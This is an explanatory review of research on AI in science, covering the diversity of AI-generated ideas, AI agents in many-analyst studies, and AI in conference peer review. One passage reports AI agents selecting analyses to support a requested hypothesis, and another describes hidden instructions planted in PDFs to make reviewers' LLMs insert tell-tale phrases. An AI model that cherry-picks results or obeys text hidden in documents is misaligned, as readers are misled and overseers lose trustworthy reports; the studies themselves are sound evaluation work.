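Tang and Yang also had a language model compare each idea's question and method with those in the starting papers. About 90% of the ideas contained a new method, but only 10.5% contained a new research question. If a field's questions rest on a mistaken assumption, new methods for answering them are unlikely to expose it.

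### Whether later human work is a fair standard

The third row measures how well the AI ideas match the "frontier", which Tang and Yang define as the most frequent tenth of keywords in a field's papers the following year. This is a reasonable test of forecasting but a poor test of exploration, because ideas score well for being about whatever becomes popular. A system with a perfect score might only be suggesting what scientists were about to do anyway. A proposal in 2010 to look for traces of phosphate in the arsenic bacterium's growth medium would probably have scored badly, since few biologists were working on the question.

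The scores of individual models add to the doubt. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the five, came closest to its human benchmark, covering 36.3% of the keywords compared with the benchmark's 39.1%, but its ideas are unlikely to have been the best. A model that often uses a field's most common terms will score well on this measure whatever it proposes.

A fourth measure has a similar weakness. It estimates an idea's impact from the citations of the 20 human-written papers most like it, so an idea in a neglected area gets a low estimate because papers in that area have few citations. Even for human-written papers, the estimate had a correlation of only about 0.16 with actual citations.

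The AI ideas matched later papers poorly and were less varied than human work, which means they clustered in areas where fewer scientists worked. Those areas could be unproductive or unjustly neglected, and only carrying out the ideas would show which. If the ideas had been more varied than human work, the poor match would not have been a concern and might even have been welcome.

### A preference for combining things

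Distances between texts measure how much ideas differ but not in what way. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compared the kinds of ideas that people and models propose. For each of 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*, an AI model identified four to eight earlier works that the paper's idea had probably grown from. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those works and proposed their own ideas. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, also sorted all human and AI ideas by the kind of research gap they addressed and the kind of method they used.

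Of the human ideas, 12.1% were meant to connect separate literatures, methods or bodies of evidence, compared with between 47.1% and 64.2% of the ideas from each of the nine models. The models were also much more likely to propose unifying existing methods (22.5% to 38.7% of their ideas, compared with 5.1% of human ideas). Chen and colleagues examined two of the models more closely and found that human ideas replaced part of an existing approach about ten times as often as the models' ideas did, and more often separated two mechanisms that earlier work had treated as one.

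This difference matters for error correction because a scientist who wants to replace a component or separate two mechanisms usually suspects that something in the earlier work is wrong, while one who wants to combine two methods can assume that both work.

The task may partly explain the models' preference. They received a handful of papers and had to find gaps across them, which is close to asking them to connect the papers. Chen and colleagues reworded the prompt and got the same result, but the models were still working from a set of papers. The human ideas also came from finished work by people who could draw on their own conversations and failed experiments.

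The automatic judge rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas as slightly more specific than the human ones, so the preference does not mean that each idea was poor. As a set, however, the model's ideas were much more concentrated on a few kinds. When two models started from the same earlier works, their ideas were more similar to each other than either model's were to the human idea.

### Hypotheses that an effect is absent

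A null hypothesis states that an expected effect or relationship does not exist, so it is the most direct way to propose that a field has made a mistake. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how often AI proposes null hypotheses. They extracted the research puzzle from each of 121,640 preprints (papers posted before journal review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences, and had 26 models propose hypotheses to solve it.

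Human authors predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model made such predictions far less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models did. Giving the models more of the paper or letting them search the web did not remove the gap. Some authors may have predicted no effect because they had already seen preliminary results, which were not available to the models. The low human rate also shows that scientists rarely proposed null hypotheses before AI arrived.

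AI did better on variety in general. Hypotheses from ordinary chat models clustered together, but those from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were about as diverse as the human authors'. This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results. When they switched on reasoning in one small model, Qwen3-8B, the share of ideas about connecting things rose from 49.7% to 71.1%. The share also rose in the only other model they tested.

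Both findings could be right. Bao and colleagues measured how far apart the hypotheses were in meaning, while Chen and colleagues counted types of idea. A model's hypotheses could all be of one type, such as combining things, and still be far apart in meaning because the things combined are very different. Bao and colleagues also compared seven reasoning models with 19 others that differed from them in many ways, so reasoning itself may not explain the greater variety.

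The scientists' own preferences could narrow the range further, so that even a varied list of AI suggestions leads to a narrow set of projects. Of the 6,749 authors who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings of AI hypotheses based on their own papers. They were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated these as less novel. How likely a hypothesis was to be true influenced them more than twice as much as its novelty. However, the scientists only said what they were willing to pursue, and they knew that the hypotheses came from AI.

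Letting an AI judge choose would bring other problems. The judges that Bao and colleagues tested rated nearly everything as fairly good, whereas scientists gave weak ideas low scores. The AI judges also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own, by 7.30 to 6.20 on a nine-point scale for DeepSeek-R1 and by 6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The scientists didn't rate their own hypotheses, so the AI judges could conceivably be right. But where both rated the same hypotheses, their novelty ratings agreed only weakly.

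### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Ratings of untested ideas are a weak guide to how well the ideas work, even when experts give them. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) showed this by recruiting 43 researchers in natural language processing and randomly assigning each an idea to carry out. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Each researcher ran the experiments, which took 103 hours on average, and then wrote a short paper. Expert reviewers scored the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares these scores, out of ten, with the scores other experts had given the same ideas beforehand.

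| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas started well ahead, but their scores fell significantly further on every measure. They finished behind, but with only 43 projects, the final differences were not statistically significant when each idea counted once. The safest conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their initial advantage. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, so newer models may do better.

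The experiment is also an example of error correction, since the trials revealed weaknesses that the first set of experts had missed. But each trial took about 100 hours of a researcher's time. If AI generates attractive ideas faster than people can test them, more of these mistaken first impressions will go uncorrected.

### How much AI narrows the ideas of people who use it

In the studies by Tang and Yang, Chen and colleagues, and Bao and colleagues, AI worked alone. Most scientists use it as an assistant, and they can reject or change what it suggests. The closest evidence on this kind of use comes from outside science. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) combined 19 studies that compared people who did creative tasks with AI to people who did them without it.

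People who used AI produced more similar work. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect size of 0.334. This is a small difference, close to the 0.29 that Baumann and colleagues found between AI reviews and other reviews at a real conference.

The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives the example of suggesting improvements to public transport, as opposed to listing creative uses for a paperclip. Research is more like solving a defined problem, so the average may understate the effect on scientists. But an experienced specialist may rely less on AI than a volunteer facing an unfamiliar task. Some evidence also suggested that people's ideas remained more alike after they stopped using AI,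 but only a few of the studies tested this.

### Forty AI analyses of one data set

Scientists who have a hypothesis and data must still make many choices, such as which cases to include and which statistical method to use. In a study published by Nate Breznau and colleagues in 2022, 73 research teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

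In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two AI agents that write and run their own code. Each agent did the task 20 times, with no memory of earlier runs. The table compares these runs with 20 of the human teams, picked at random. An estimate counts as clear if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Overlap is the number of choices two analyses share, divided by the number that at least one of them makes.

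| | Human teams | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of analyses per team or run | 15.9 | 17.9 | 52.9 |
| Median overlap between two analyses | about 0.45 | 0.70 | about 0.45 |
| Clear negative effect | 22.1% | 23.4% | 19.3% |
| No clear effect | 58.5% | 60.8% | 76.8% |
| Clear positive effect | 19.4% | 15.8% | 3.8% |

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the humans' variety of method and Claude Code exceeded it. This is the best evidence against the view that AI must make research more uniform. The overlap figures support the conclusion about Claude Code, which produced over three times as many analyses as the humans, differing from one another about as much as the humans' did. The figures give less support to the conclusion about Codex, which produced about as many analyses as the human teams, but considerably more similar ones.

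Both agents also varied less than the human teams in their choice of countries. Claude Code, for example, used the 13 countries from a well-known earlier study in half its runs, while the human teams spread their choices more evenly. An error caused by using those 13 countries would be harder to spot in a set of Claude Code's analyses than in a set of human ones.

The agents' estimates and conclusions were mostly close to the humans'. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in two of its 20 runs and Codex in three, compared with eight of 72 human teams. However, some of the agreement may reflect what the agents had read, because they could search the web and the human study was already well known.

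### When variety helps and when it offers a choice of conclusions

Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to try different defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code declared support in 18 of 20 runs (90%), up from two (10%). Yet the average share of its estimates that were clearly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Codex changed little, declaring support in five runs instead of three.

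To explain this, the researchers distinguish two layers of an analysis. The design layer is the choice of how to analyse the data, and the verdict layer is the step from the resulting estimates to a stated conclusion. The instruction changed Claude Code's verdicts far more than its estimates.

In a run of 50 analyses with Claude Code's usual mix of results, about ten would support the hypothesis, two would contradict it and 38 would show no clear effect. A reader who saw all 50 would learn that the support is weak, and could look for the choice that separates the ten from the rest. Variety in the design layer thus helps correction by exposing a result that depends on one questionable decision. A reader who saw only the best of the ten would think the hypothesis had passed a sound test. Running more analyses would better inform a reader who sees them all, but would also give a biased analyst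 more results to choose from.

One safeguard is to fix a decision rule in advance, such as requiring a clear negative effect in at least four of six outcomes. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to leaving out such rules. The number of plans with an explicit rule fell from 11 to eight, and at least ten of the 12 runs without one found support.

Their own counts suggest this can't be the whole explanation. Of the 18 runs that found support, at most 12 lacked a rule, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule found support. Under the neutral instruction, none of the 11 runs with a rule did. Claude Code wrote its own rules after reading the instruction, and it used fewer of the most demanding kind. A rule probably protects against a biased verdict only if someone without a stake in the result sets it or holds the analyst to it.

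Claude Code did roughly what it was told. The danger is that a reader could see the verdict without the instruction. The experiment used one data set and two agents, only one of which changed its verdicts, and prompts stood in for real users. A real scientist might hint at the desired answer over several days, or might look at the estimates and reject the agent's verdict. Nobody gave the human teams a similar instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that AI is easier to steer than people are.

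### Whether a stated belief is enough

Alizadeh and colleagues also tried a subtler prompt, which described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration reduces support for social policy. The prompt did not change the average estimates. The number of verdicts supporting that hypothesis rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, but these increases could be due to chance.

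Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) got a different result on the same question in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*. They gave some agents a pro-immigration belief and others an anti-immigration one, and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The average gap between the two groups' reported estimates was 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes.

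The way the agents worked probably explains much of the disagreement. Miao and colleagues had each agent run ten rounds of ten analyses, review the results after each round, and then report one of the 100. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round and then diverged. For instance, when a simple analysis gave a negative estimate, an anti-immigration agent took it as evidence, while a pro-immigration agent attributed it to differences between countries and tried another method. The final choice of one result widened the gap further. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all of a run's estimates, which would hide such selection. They also compared an agent that held a belief with a neutral one, and that gap should be smaller than the gap between two agents with opposing beliefs.

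In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested both kinds of prompt in 4,946 runs with four models and three other data sets. Telling agents that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. But when agents were encouraged to search for support, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the data set, than when they were told it was implausible. The effect of an explicit instruction therefore extends beyond Claude Code and the immigration data.

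Reviewers may struggle to detect this from a finished report. In Miao and colleagues' study, 86% of the reported analyses passed an AI check for major errors, and the pass rates were similar for agents with opposing beliefs. Bertran and colleagues used an AI auditor that read the complete record of each run, including the discarded analyses. It rejected 57% of the runs in which the AI was most strongly encouraged to find support, compared with 23% of the neutral runs. The blatant encouragement made the auditor's task easier, but the auditor also had evidence that journal referees rarely see.

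### Using many analyses to check one

Cheap AI analyses can also reveal that a published result is fragile. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents list the defensible ways to analyse the data behind ten published studies, discard the invalid ones and run the rest. The effects mostly kept their direction, but many lost statistical significance. Five of the ten papers had described a result as robust, but the new analyses did not support that claim. Each paper cost tens of dollars to reanalyse.

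Such a check can only be as thorough as the list of alternatives. In an earlier part of the study, Gao and Xiao gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data. The agents' analyses differed much as human researchers' do, but used a narrower range of methods. Different models tended to use different measures, so using several models should lengthen the list.

Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of the agents' estimates, but the spread collapsed once the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they copied those reports. The simulations of shared advice predict a similar collapse when everyone adopts the leading team's choices. Agreement among agents that have seen the same reports is therefore poor evidence that a result is right.

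Sound human work can also look suspect if the agents leave out valid methods. Miao and colleagues propose an "m-value", which measures how extreme a reported result is among all the defensible analyses that AI agents produce from the same data. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the human analyses had an m-value below 0.05, which puts them in the most extreme 5%. The researchers take this as a sign of selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human analyses used methods that never appeared among the agents' analyses, so some human results may have looked extreme only because the agents hadn't tried those methods.

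## What happened when conferences let AI into reviewing

Researchers control what the AI does in an experiment, but at a real conference thousands of reviewers decide for themselves how to use it, and many never mention that they did. Since late 2024, three large conferences have run official trials during live reviewing. ICLR tested AI feedback on reviewers' drafts, the general AI conference AAAI gave every paper an AI review, and ICML compared two rules for reviewers' own use of AI.

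### How many reviews AI wrote at ICLR 2026

ICLR let reviewers for its 2026 conference use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The conference publishes its reviews, so Pangram Labs, a company that sells AI-text detection, was able to run its software on all of them. The company's report, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), says the software classed 15,899 of about 75,800 reviews (21%) as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. As a check, the company ran the software on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, and it classed none as fully AI-generated.

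The AI-generated reviews were longer and gave higher scores than the other reviews. Emi argues that reviewers must have let AI judge the papers as well as write the reviews, because rewording a review shouldn't change its score. The AI referees that Baumann and colleagues tested also gave higher scores than people did, which fits this explanation. But reviewers who let AI do the writing may be lenient for other reasons, such as having only skimmed the paper.

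ICLR's organisers responded within days, saying they would use detectors to decide which reviews needed a closer look, but would punish reviewers only for very poor work, such as reviews with false claims or invented references. According to their later retrospective, they ran two detectors on all 76,139 reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs weighed this when reporting low-quality reviews, and reviewers with repeated reports will lose their place in the reviewer pool. The organisers did not want to penalise people who had used AI for the writing but whose judgements were sound. The retrospective does not give the number of flagged reviews, so it can't confirm the 21% figure.

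### What detectors confuse

*Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested Pangram's detector and four others on 50,156 reviews of known origin. The researchers started with 3,499 reviews people wrote in 2017 or earlier, then had language models produce versions with different amounts of human input. The table shows Pangram's results on the harder part of the test, which used newer models and more varied prompts.

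| How the review came about | Classed as fully AI-generated |
|---|---|
| A person wrote it alone | 0% |
| A person wrote it and AI polished it | 3.1% |
| AI expanded a person's main points | 92.6% |
| AI wrote it from a basic prompt | 97.0% |
| AI wrote it from an elaborate prompt | 99.3% |

The detector is good at detecting AI-written text, but it can't show whose judgement the text expresses. In the third row, a person supplied the main criticisms, and an AI with access to the paper expanded them to about four times their length. Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% at ICLR may include many such reviews.

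Mislabeled reviews that were carefully polished with AI can't explain much of the 21%. Even if people had written all 75,800 reviews and polished them this way, an error rate of 3.1% would produce only about 2,350 false labels. But the error rate rose to around 20% when careless instructions led the model to add its own content. This can happen when reviewers attach the paper or set a generous word limit, because the model adds text to reach the limit.

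The count could also be too low, because a review would probably be classified as human-written if the reviewer asked a model for a paper's flaws and then described them in her own words. The 21% is therefore a fair estimate of how many reviews are mostly AI-written text, but a poor estimate of how many papers an AI judged. Shared errors depend mostly on how many papers an AI judged.

### Two rules at ICML 2026

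ICML banned reviewers from using LLMs in 2025. For 2026 it introduced a conservative policy, which kept the ban, and a permissive policy, which let reviewers use LLMs to understand the paper and related work and to polish their writing, but not to assess the paper or draft the review. ICML's *LLM Policy* describes the two policies as an attempt to balance competing aims, such as respecting authors who don't want their papers fed to LLMs while accepting how reviewers now work.

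*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the policies, run with the organisers. Authors and reviewers first stated their preferences. Of the 23,918 main-track papers, 7,041 had authors who insisted on the ban, and 16,877 had authors who accepted either policy. The organisers switched a random 10% of these 16,877 papers to the ban, so that only reviewers bound by it could assess them. The other 15,191 stayed under the permissive policy, though some of their reviewers were still bound by the ban.

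| Average outcome | 1,686 papers under the ban | 15,191 papers under the permissive policy |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Length of review (characters) | 3,383 | 3,633 |

The organisers also randomly assigned some reviewers who were happy with either policy and whose papers all allowed AI use, putting 1,008 under the ban and 912 under the permissive policy. For the 940 papers with at least one reviewer from each group, Kim and colleagues compared the two groups' reviews of the same paper. The average scores differed by only 0.002.

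Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer in the comparison of papers and about 5.5% longer in the comparison of reviewers. Area chairs rated them slightly higher in the comparison of papers, but adjusting for length halved that advantage. The comparison of reviewers showed no difference in quality.

The gap in acceptance rates could easily be due to chance. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate under the ban could be anything from about 1.7 percentage points lower to 2.7 points higher. AI could also have changed which papers got in without changing the acceptance rate, if it led ICML's reviewers to accept some flawed papers and reject as many sound ones. The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 accepted almost equal numbers of papers but agreed on only about half of them.

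### How breaking the rules hides an effect

The trial compares two policies, both of which left judgement to people. Even if everyone had followed the rules, it would have shown only the effect of letting reviewers use AI for reading and polishing. It could not have shown how AI reviews compare with human ones.

Many reviewers broke the rules on LLM use. In an anonymous survey after reviewing ended, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used an LLM. Of those under the permissive policy, 91.5% said they had used one, and 36.5% reported at least one forbidden use, such as brainstorming criticisms or drafting part of the review. In the same group, 40.7% reported using an LLM to check a paper's technical correctness. This is the use most directly related to catching errors, but the policy did not say whether it was allowed.

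When people under both policies use AI, the difference between the policies understates the effect of AI use:

measured difference = effect of using AI × (share using it under the permissive policy − share using it under the ban)

Suppose using AI raises a reviewer's score by 0.10 points. If everyone under the permissive policy used it and nobody under the ban did, the trial would measure an effect of 0.10. With the shares of AI users from the survey, the measured effect would be 0.069 (0.10 × (0.915 − 0.225)), because reviewers who would use AI under both policies, or under neither, add nothing to the difference between the groups.

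If the policies affect scores only through AI use, the difference in scores between policies also gives an estimate of the effect of AI use. For reviewers of the same paper, the 95% confidence interval for that difference was about −0.07 to 0.07. Dividing by 0.69 gives an interval of about −0.10 to 0.10 for the effect of AI use, so on these figures AI use hardly affects scores.

The survey may overstate how well reviewers obeyed the policies, however. Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram's detector on 500 reviews from each group of randomized reviewers. It classed 48.2% as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. By this measure the policies changed AI use by only 12.8 percentage points, and dividing by 0.128 widens the interval to about half a point in either direction. A half-point difference on a six-point scale could change the decision on many borderline papers.

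Both measures of AI use are imperfect. The detector responds only to AI-written text, so it misses reviewers who used AI just to understand a paper. The survey depends on honest answers from reviewers who chose to reply. Of those who answered a question about awards, 41% had received the conference's top award, compared with 25% of all reviewers. The trial is good evidence that choosing between these two policies makes little difference to average scores, but much weaker evidence that AI use makes little difference.

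### Whether bans can be enforced

ICML also tried to catch reviewers who broke the ban. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added instructions to each PDF, hidden from human readers, telling any LLM to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write both by accident. They estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one such false match among all the reviews under the ban. A person also checked every flagged review, in case the reviewer had noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

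The method flagged 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use LLMs. Of these reviewers, 398 were serving as the designated reviewer for a submission of their own. The organisers rejected the 497 papers submitted by those 398 and removed all the flagged reviews. Some area chairs then had to look for replacements.

The method rarely flags an innocent reviewer, but it misses most violations. It caught fewer than 5% of the roughly 11,000 reviewers under the ban. Kim and colleagues excluded those reviewers from their survey, and 22.5% of the respondents under the ban still admitted using an LLM. Reviewers can escape detection by rewriting the output or removing the hidden text. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have caught only the most careless, and some survey respondents said the method was already obsolete.

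Whether ordinary detectors could do better depends on what the conference forbids. If reviewers may use AI only for polishing, permitted and forbidden reviews look too similar for detectors to separate reliably. Saha and colleagues note that at a conference with 75,000 reviews, wrongly flagging 3% would mean 2,250 false accusations. Under a complete ban, an accusation is more likely to be right, because Pangram's detector classed none of the purely human reviews as even partly AI-written. But the detector would miss 74.7% of AI-polished reviews.

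Some reviewers may also use "humanizing" software, which rewrites text to evade detectors. In one part of the test, Pangram's detector correctly classed every fully AI-generated review before humanizing, but only 44.6% afterward. It classed another 48.2% as mixed, so most would still count as violations under a complete ban. Honest reviewers who use the software to avoid a false accusation could make one more likely. Among reviews that people had written themselves and only polished with AI, another detector, GPTZero, classed 3.0% as AI-generated before humanizing and 65.6% afterward.

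A complete ban can deter reviewers from submitting whole AI-written reviews, while a polishing-only rule depends almost entirely on trust. Neither rule can stop a reviewer from privately asking a model what is wrong with a paper. ICML's reviewers often blamed inappropriate AI use on excessive workloads and unclear boundaries, which punishment doesn't fix.

Enforcing the rule also did not necessarily improve decisions. Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the flagged reviews, so some of the deleted ones may have contained correct criticisms. The 497 papers were rejected regardless of whether they were sound.

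### AI feedback for reviewers at ICLR 2025

AI can also help reviewers without judging the paper for them. In late 2024, during reviewing for its 2025 conference, ICLR tested a system that commented on reviews after people had submitted them. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system looked for vague criticisms, misunderstandings of the paper and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested comments, further copies merged, checked and formatted them, and automated tests blocked unsuitable feedback. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and authors and area chairs never saw it.

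The researchers randomly selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews for AI feedback, and 18,946 received it. Most of the other selected reviews were already good enough to need none. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group.

That comparison slightly overstates the system's effect, because the control group included reviews that would not have needed feedback. A fairer comparison counts every review selected for feedback, whether or not it received any. Reviewers revised at least 22.4% of these (5,031 of 22,467), so the system raised the revision rate by at least 13 percentage points. This is still a large effect for an optional message that cost about 50 cents.

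The revisions mostly made criticisms clearer. For example, one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The AI pointed out that the paper already reported results for one version, so the reviewer asked instead about a newer version on a particular data set. Two AI researchers compared 100 pairs of original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues chose these pairs from cases where the reviewer had adopted more than 60% of the AI's suggestions, so the average revision was probably a smaller improvement.

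Feedback also led to slightly longer discussions, with authors' replies 6% longer and reviewers' responses to them 5.5% longer. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review selected for feedback and 30.8% for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Clearer criticism could help correct errors, since authors can't fix a problem they don't understand. But the designers told the system not to suggest new criticisms. It also rarely corrected a reviewer's misunderstanding, because it had to be certain of the mistake and quote the passage that proved it. The trial shows that AI can help reviewers explain the flaws they find, but it did not test whether AI helps them find more.

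*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 of the reviewers and interviewed nine. Of those surveyed, 78.4% had considered revising their reviews and 56.9% revised them. The revision rate in the trial was 26.6%, so this group was unusually receptive to the feedback. Those who described their revisions had mainly added explanations or clarified their wording. One reported "some language changes, but not my decisions". Others dismissed the feedback as redundant or concerned only with expression.

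More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. The survey can't show whether this was because their reviews needed less work or because they were more set in their ways. On average, the reviewers did not report feeling less responsible for their reviews. Chen and colleagues' sample is too small to settle whether AI help weakens reviewers' sense of responsibility, but AI feedback that arrives after a reviewer has formed an opinion should threaten independent judgement less than an AI draft that arrives before.

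### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

AAAI went further and produced AI reviews itself. All 22,977 papers that reached full review for its 2026 conference received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system wrote all the AI reviews within a day for less than $1 each, using credits that OpenAI donated. The AI gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer.

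The system looked for errors in each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, one at a time. It could search the web for earlier work and run code to check mathematics. It then wrote a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it.

Authors and committee members submitted 5,834 survey responses, each about one review. They rated their agreement with statements about the review on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table shows their largest advantages and all three disadvantages.

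| Criterion | AI's advantage over human reviews |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
| Raising points not previously considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors in the review | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

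Respondents found the AI better at spotting technical errors but also more prone to making them. In written comments, they complained most often that it judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly. They also found its reviews too long.

These ratings call for some caution, because people chose whether to respond and knew which reviews came from AI. Authors also supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors judge reviews of their own work more harshly than committee members do, this imbalance would skew the combined averages in the AI's favor. It can't fully explain the AI's higher ratings, though, because the preference for AI reviews was even stronger among authors.

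Of the committee members who responded, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught. This supports using AI and human reviewers together. But only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Either reviewers ignored useful criticism, or most papers had no serious undiscovered flaws. It's impossible to tell which from a survey without independently checking the papers.

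Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 errors planted in papers from the previous year's conference. Its final reviews caught 63.9% of them, while a single request to a language model caught 42.9%. The final reviews caught 76.4% of errors of correctness but only 44.8% of errors about significance, which matches respondents' complaints that the system judged importance poorly.

The system had found 53.3% of those errors in the stage devoted to significance, so it dropped some when it compiled its findings into one review. A conference that wants to catch errors might therefore do better to let area chairs see the detailed findings, even if authors see a shorter version.

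The test did not include human referees, so it can't show that the AI would outperform them. It also did not include unaltered papers, which would have shown how often the system raised false alarms. One AI model planted the errors and another judged whether the reviews had found them, so the planted errors may be easier for an AI to recognise than those scientists make.

### Whether decisions became more correct

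None of these projects measured whether the conferences accepted fewer flawed papers without rejecting more sound ones. The trials at ICML and ICLR compared acceptance rates, not the soundness of the accepted papers. AAAI gave every paper an AI review, so it had no comparison group. Ratings by authors and area chairs can't replace such a measurement, because they don't reveal errors that the raters also missed. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that AI-generated reviews may appear better without being more accurate.

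A conference could test whether AI reviews reduce errors in accepted papers by giving them to a random half of submissions and having specialists audit the accepted papers from both halves. The specialists would check proofs and rerun code without knowing which papers had received an AI review. They would also need to audit some rejected papers, because a committee that rejected nearly everything would accept few flawed papers.

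Such an audit would have to be large. If 10% of accepted papers contain a serious error and AI reviews would cut this to 7%, specialists would need to audit about 1,350 accepted papers from each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Waiting for failed replications and retractions would take less work but be slower, and it would make whichever group attracted less scrutiny look better.

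A trial with planted errors would need far fewer papers, because the researchers would know that each altered paper had a serious flaw. If committees rejected 40% of these papers without AI and 55% with it, about 170 in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Authors could volunteer altered copies of their work, and organisers would remove these before publication. Other committees could review the originals to show whether AI also led them to reject more sound papers.

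Peer review may have a lot of room to improve at catching errors. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Researchers could plant errors in papers for trials like one at NeurIPS in 2026, which randomly assigned volunteers to review without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help.

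## What publication records show about the range of science

Publication records reflect how scientists choose to use AI in their own work, whereas experiments show how AI systems choose citations and hypotheses on tasks that researchers set. The records also reflect everything else that affects scientists' work. Researchers who study them disagree about whether AI narrows or broadens science, partly because they define "using AI" differently. Some count papers that use AI as a research method, such as a neural network that finds tumours in scans. Others count papers that an LLM seems to have helped write.

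### Papers that use AI as a method

The best-known evidence of narrowing comes from *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). The study exam同 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It left out computer science and mathematics, where most developers of AI publish, to focus on how other sciences use AI.

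To identify the AI papers, the researchers trained a language model on titles and abstracts, starting with examples from eight AI journals and conferences. They then used the model to find other publications in which more than 80% of papers seemed to involve AI, and trained it again on those. To check the results, twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers, with three experts reading each one. The experts agreed almost completely, and the model scored 0.875 against their majority verdicts, where 1 would mean that it missed no AI papers and wrongly included no others. It classed 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, as using AI.

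Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it also led their first project 1.37 years sooner. However, papers that used AI had a 4.63% smaller "knowledge extent", a measure of how widely a sample of papers is spread over topics. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields. Follow-on engagement, which measures how often papers that cite the same original also cite one another, was 22% lower for AI papers.

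### How knowledge extent works

Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a discipline, averaged their embeddings to find the centre, and measured the distance from the centre to the farthest paper. If p₁ to pₙ are the embeddings:

centre = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

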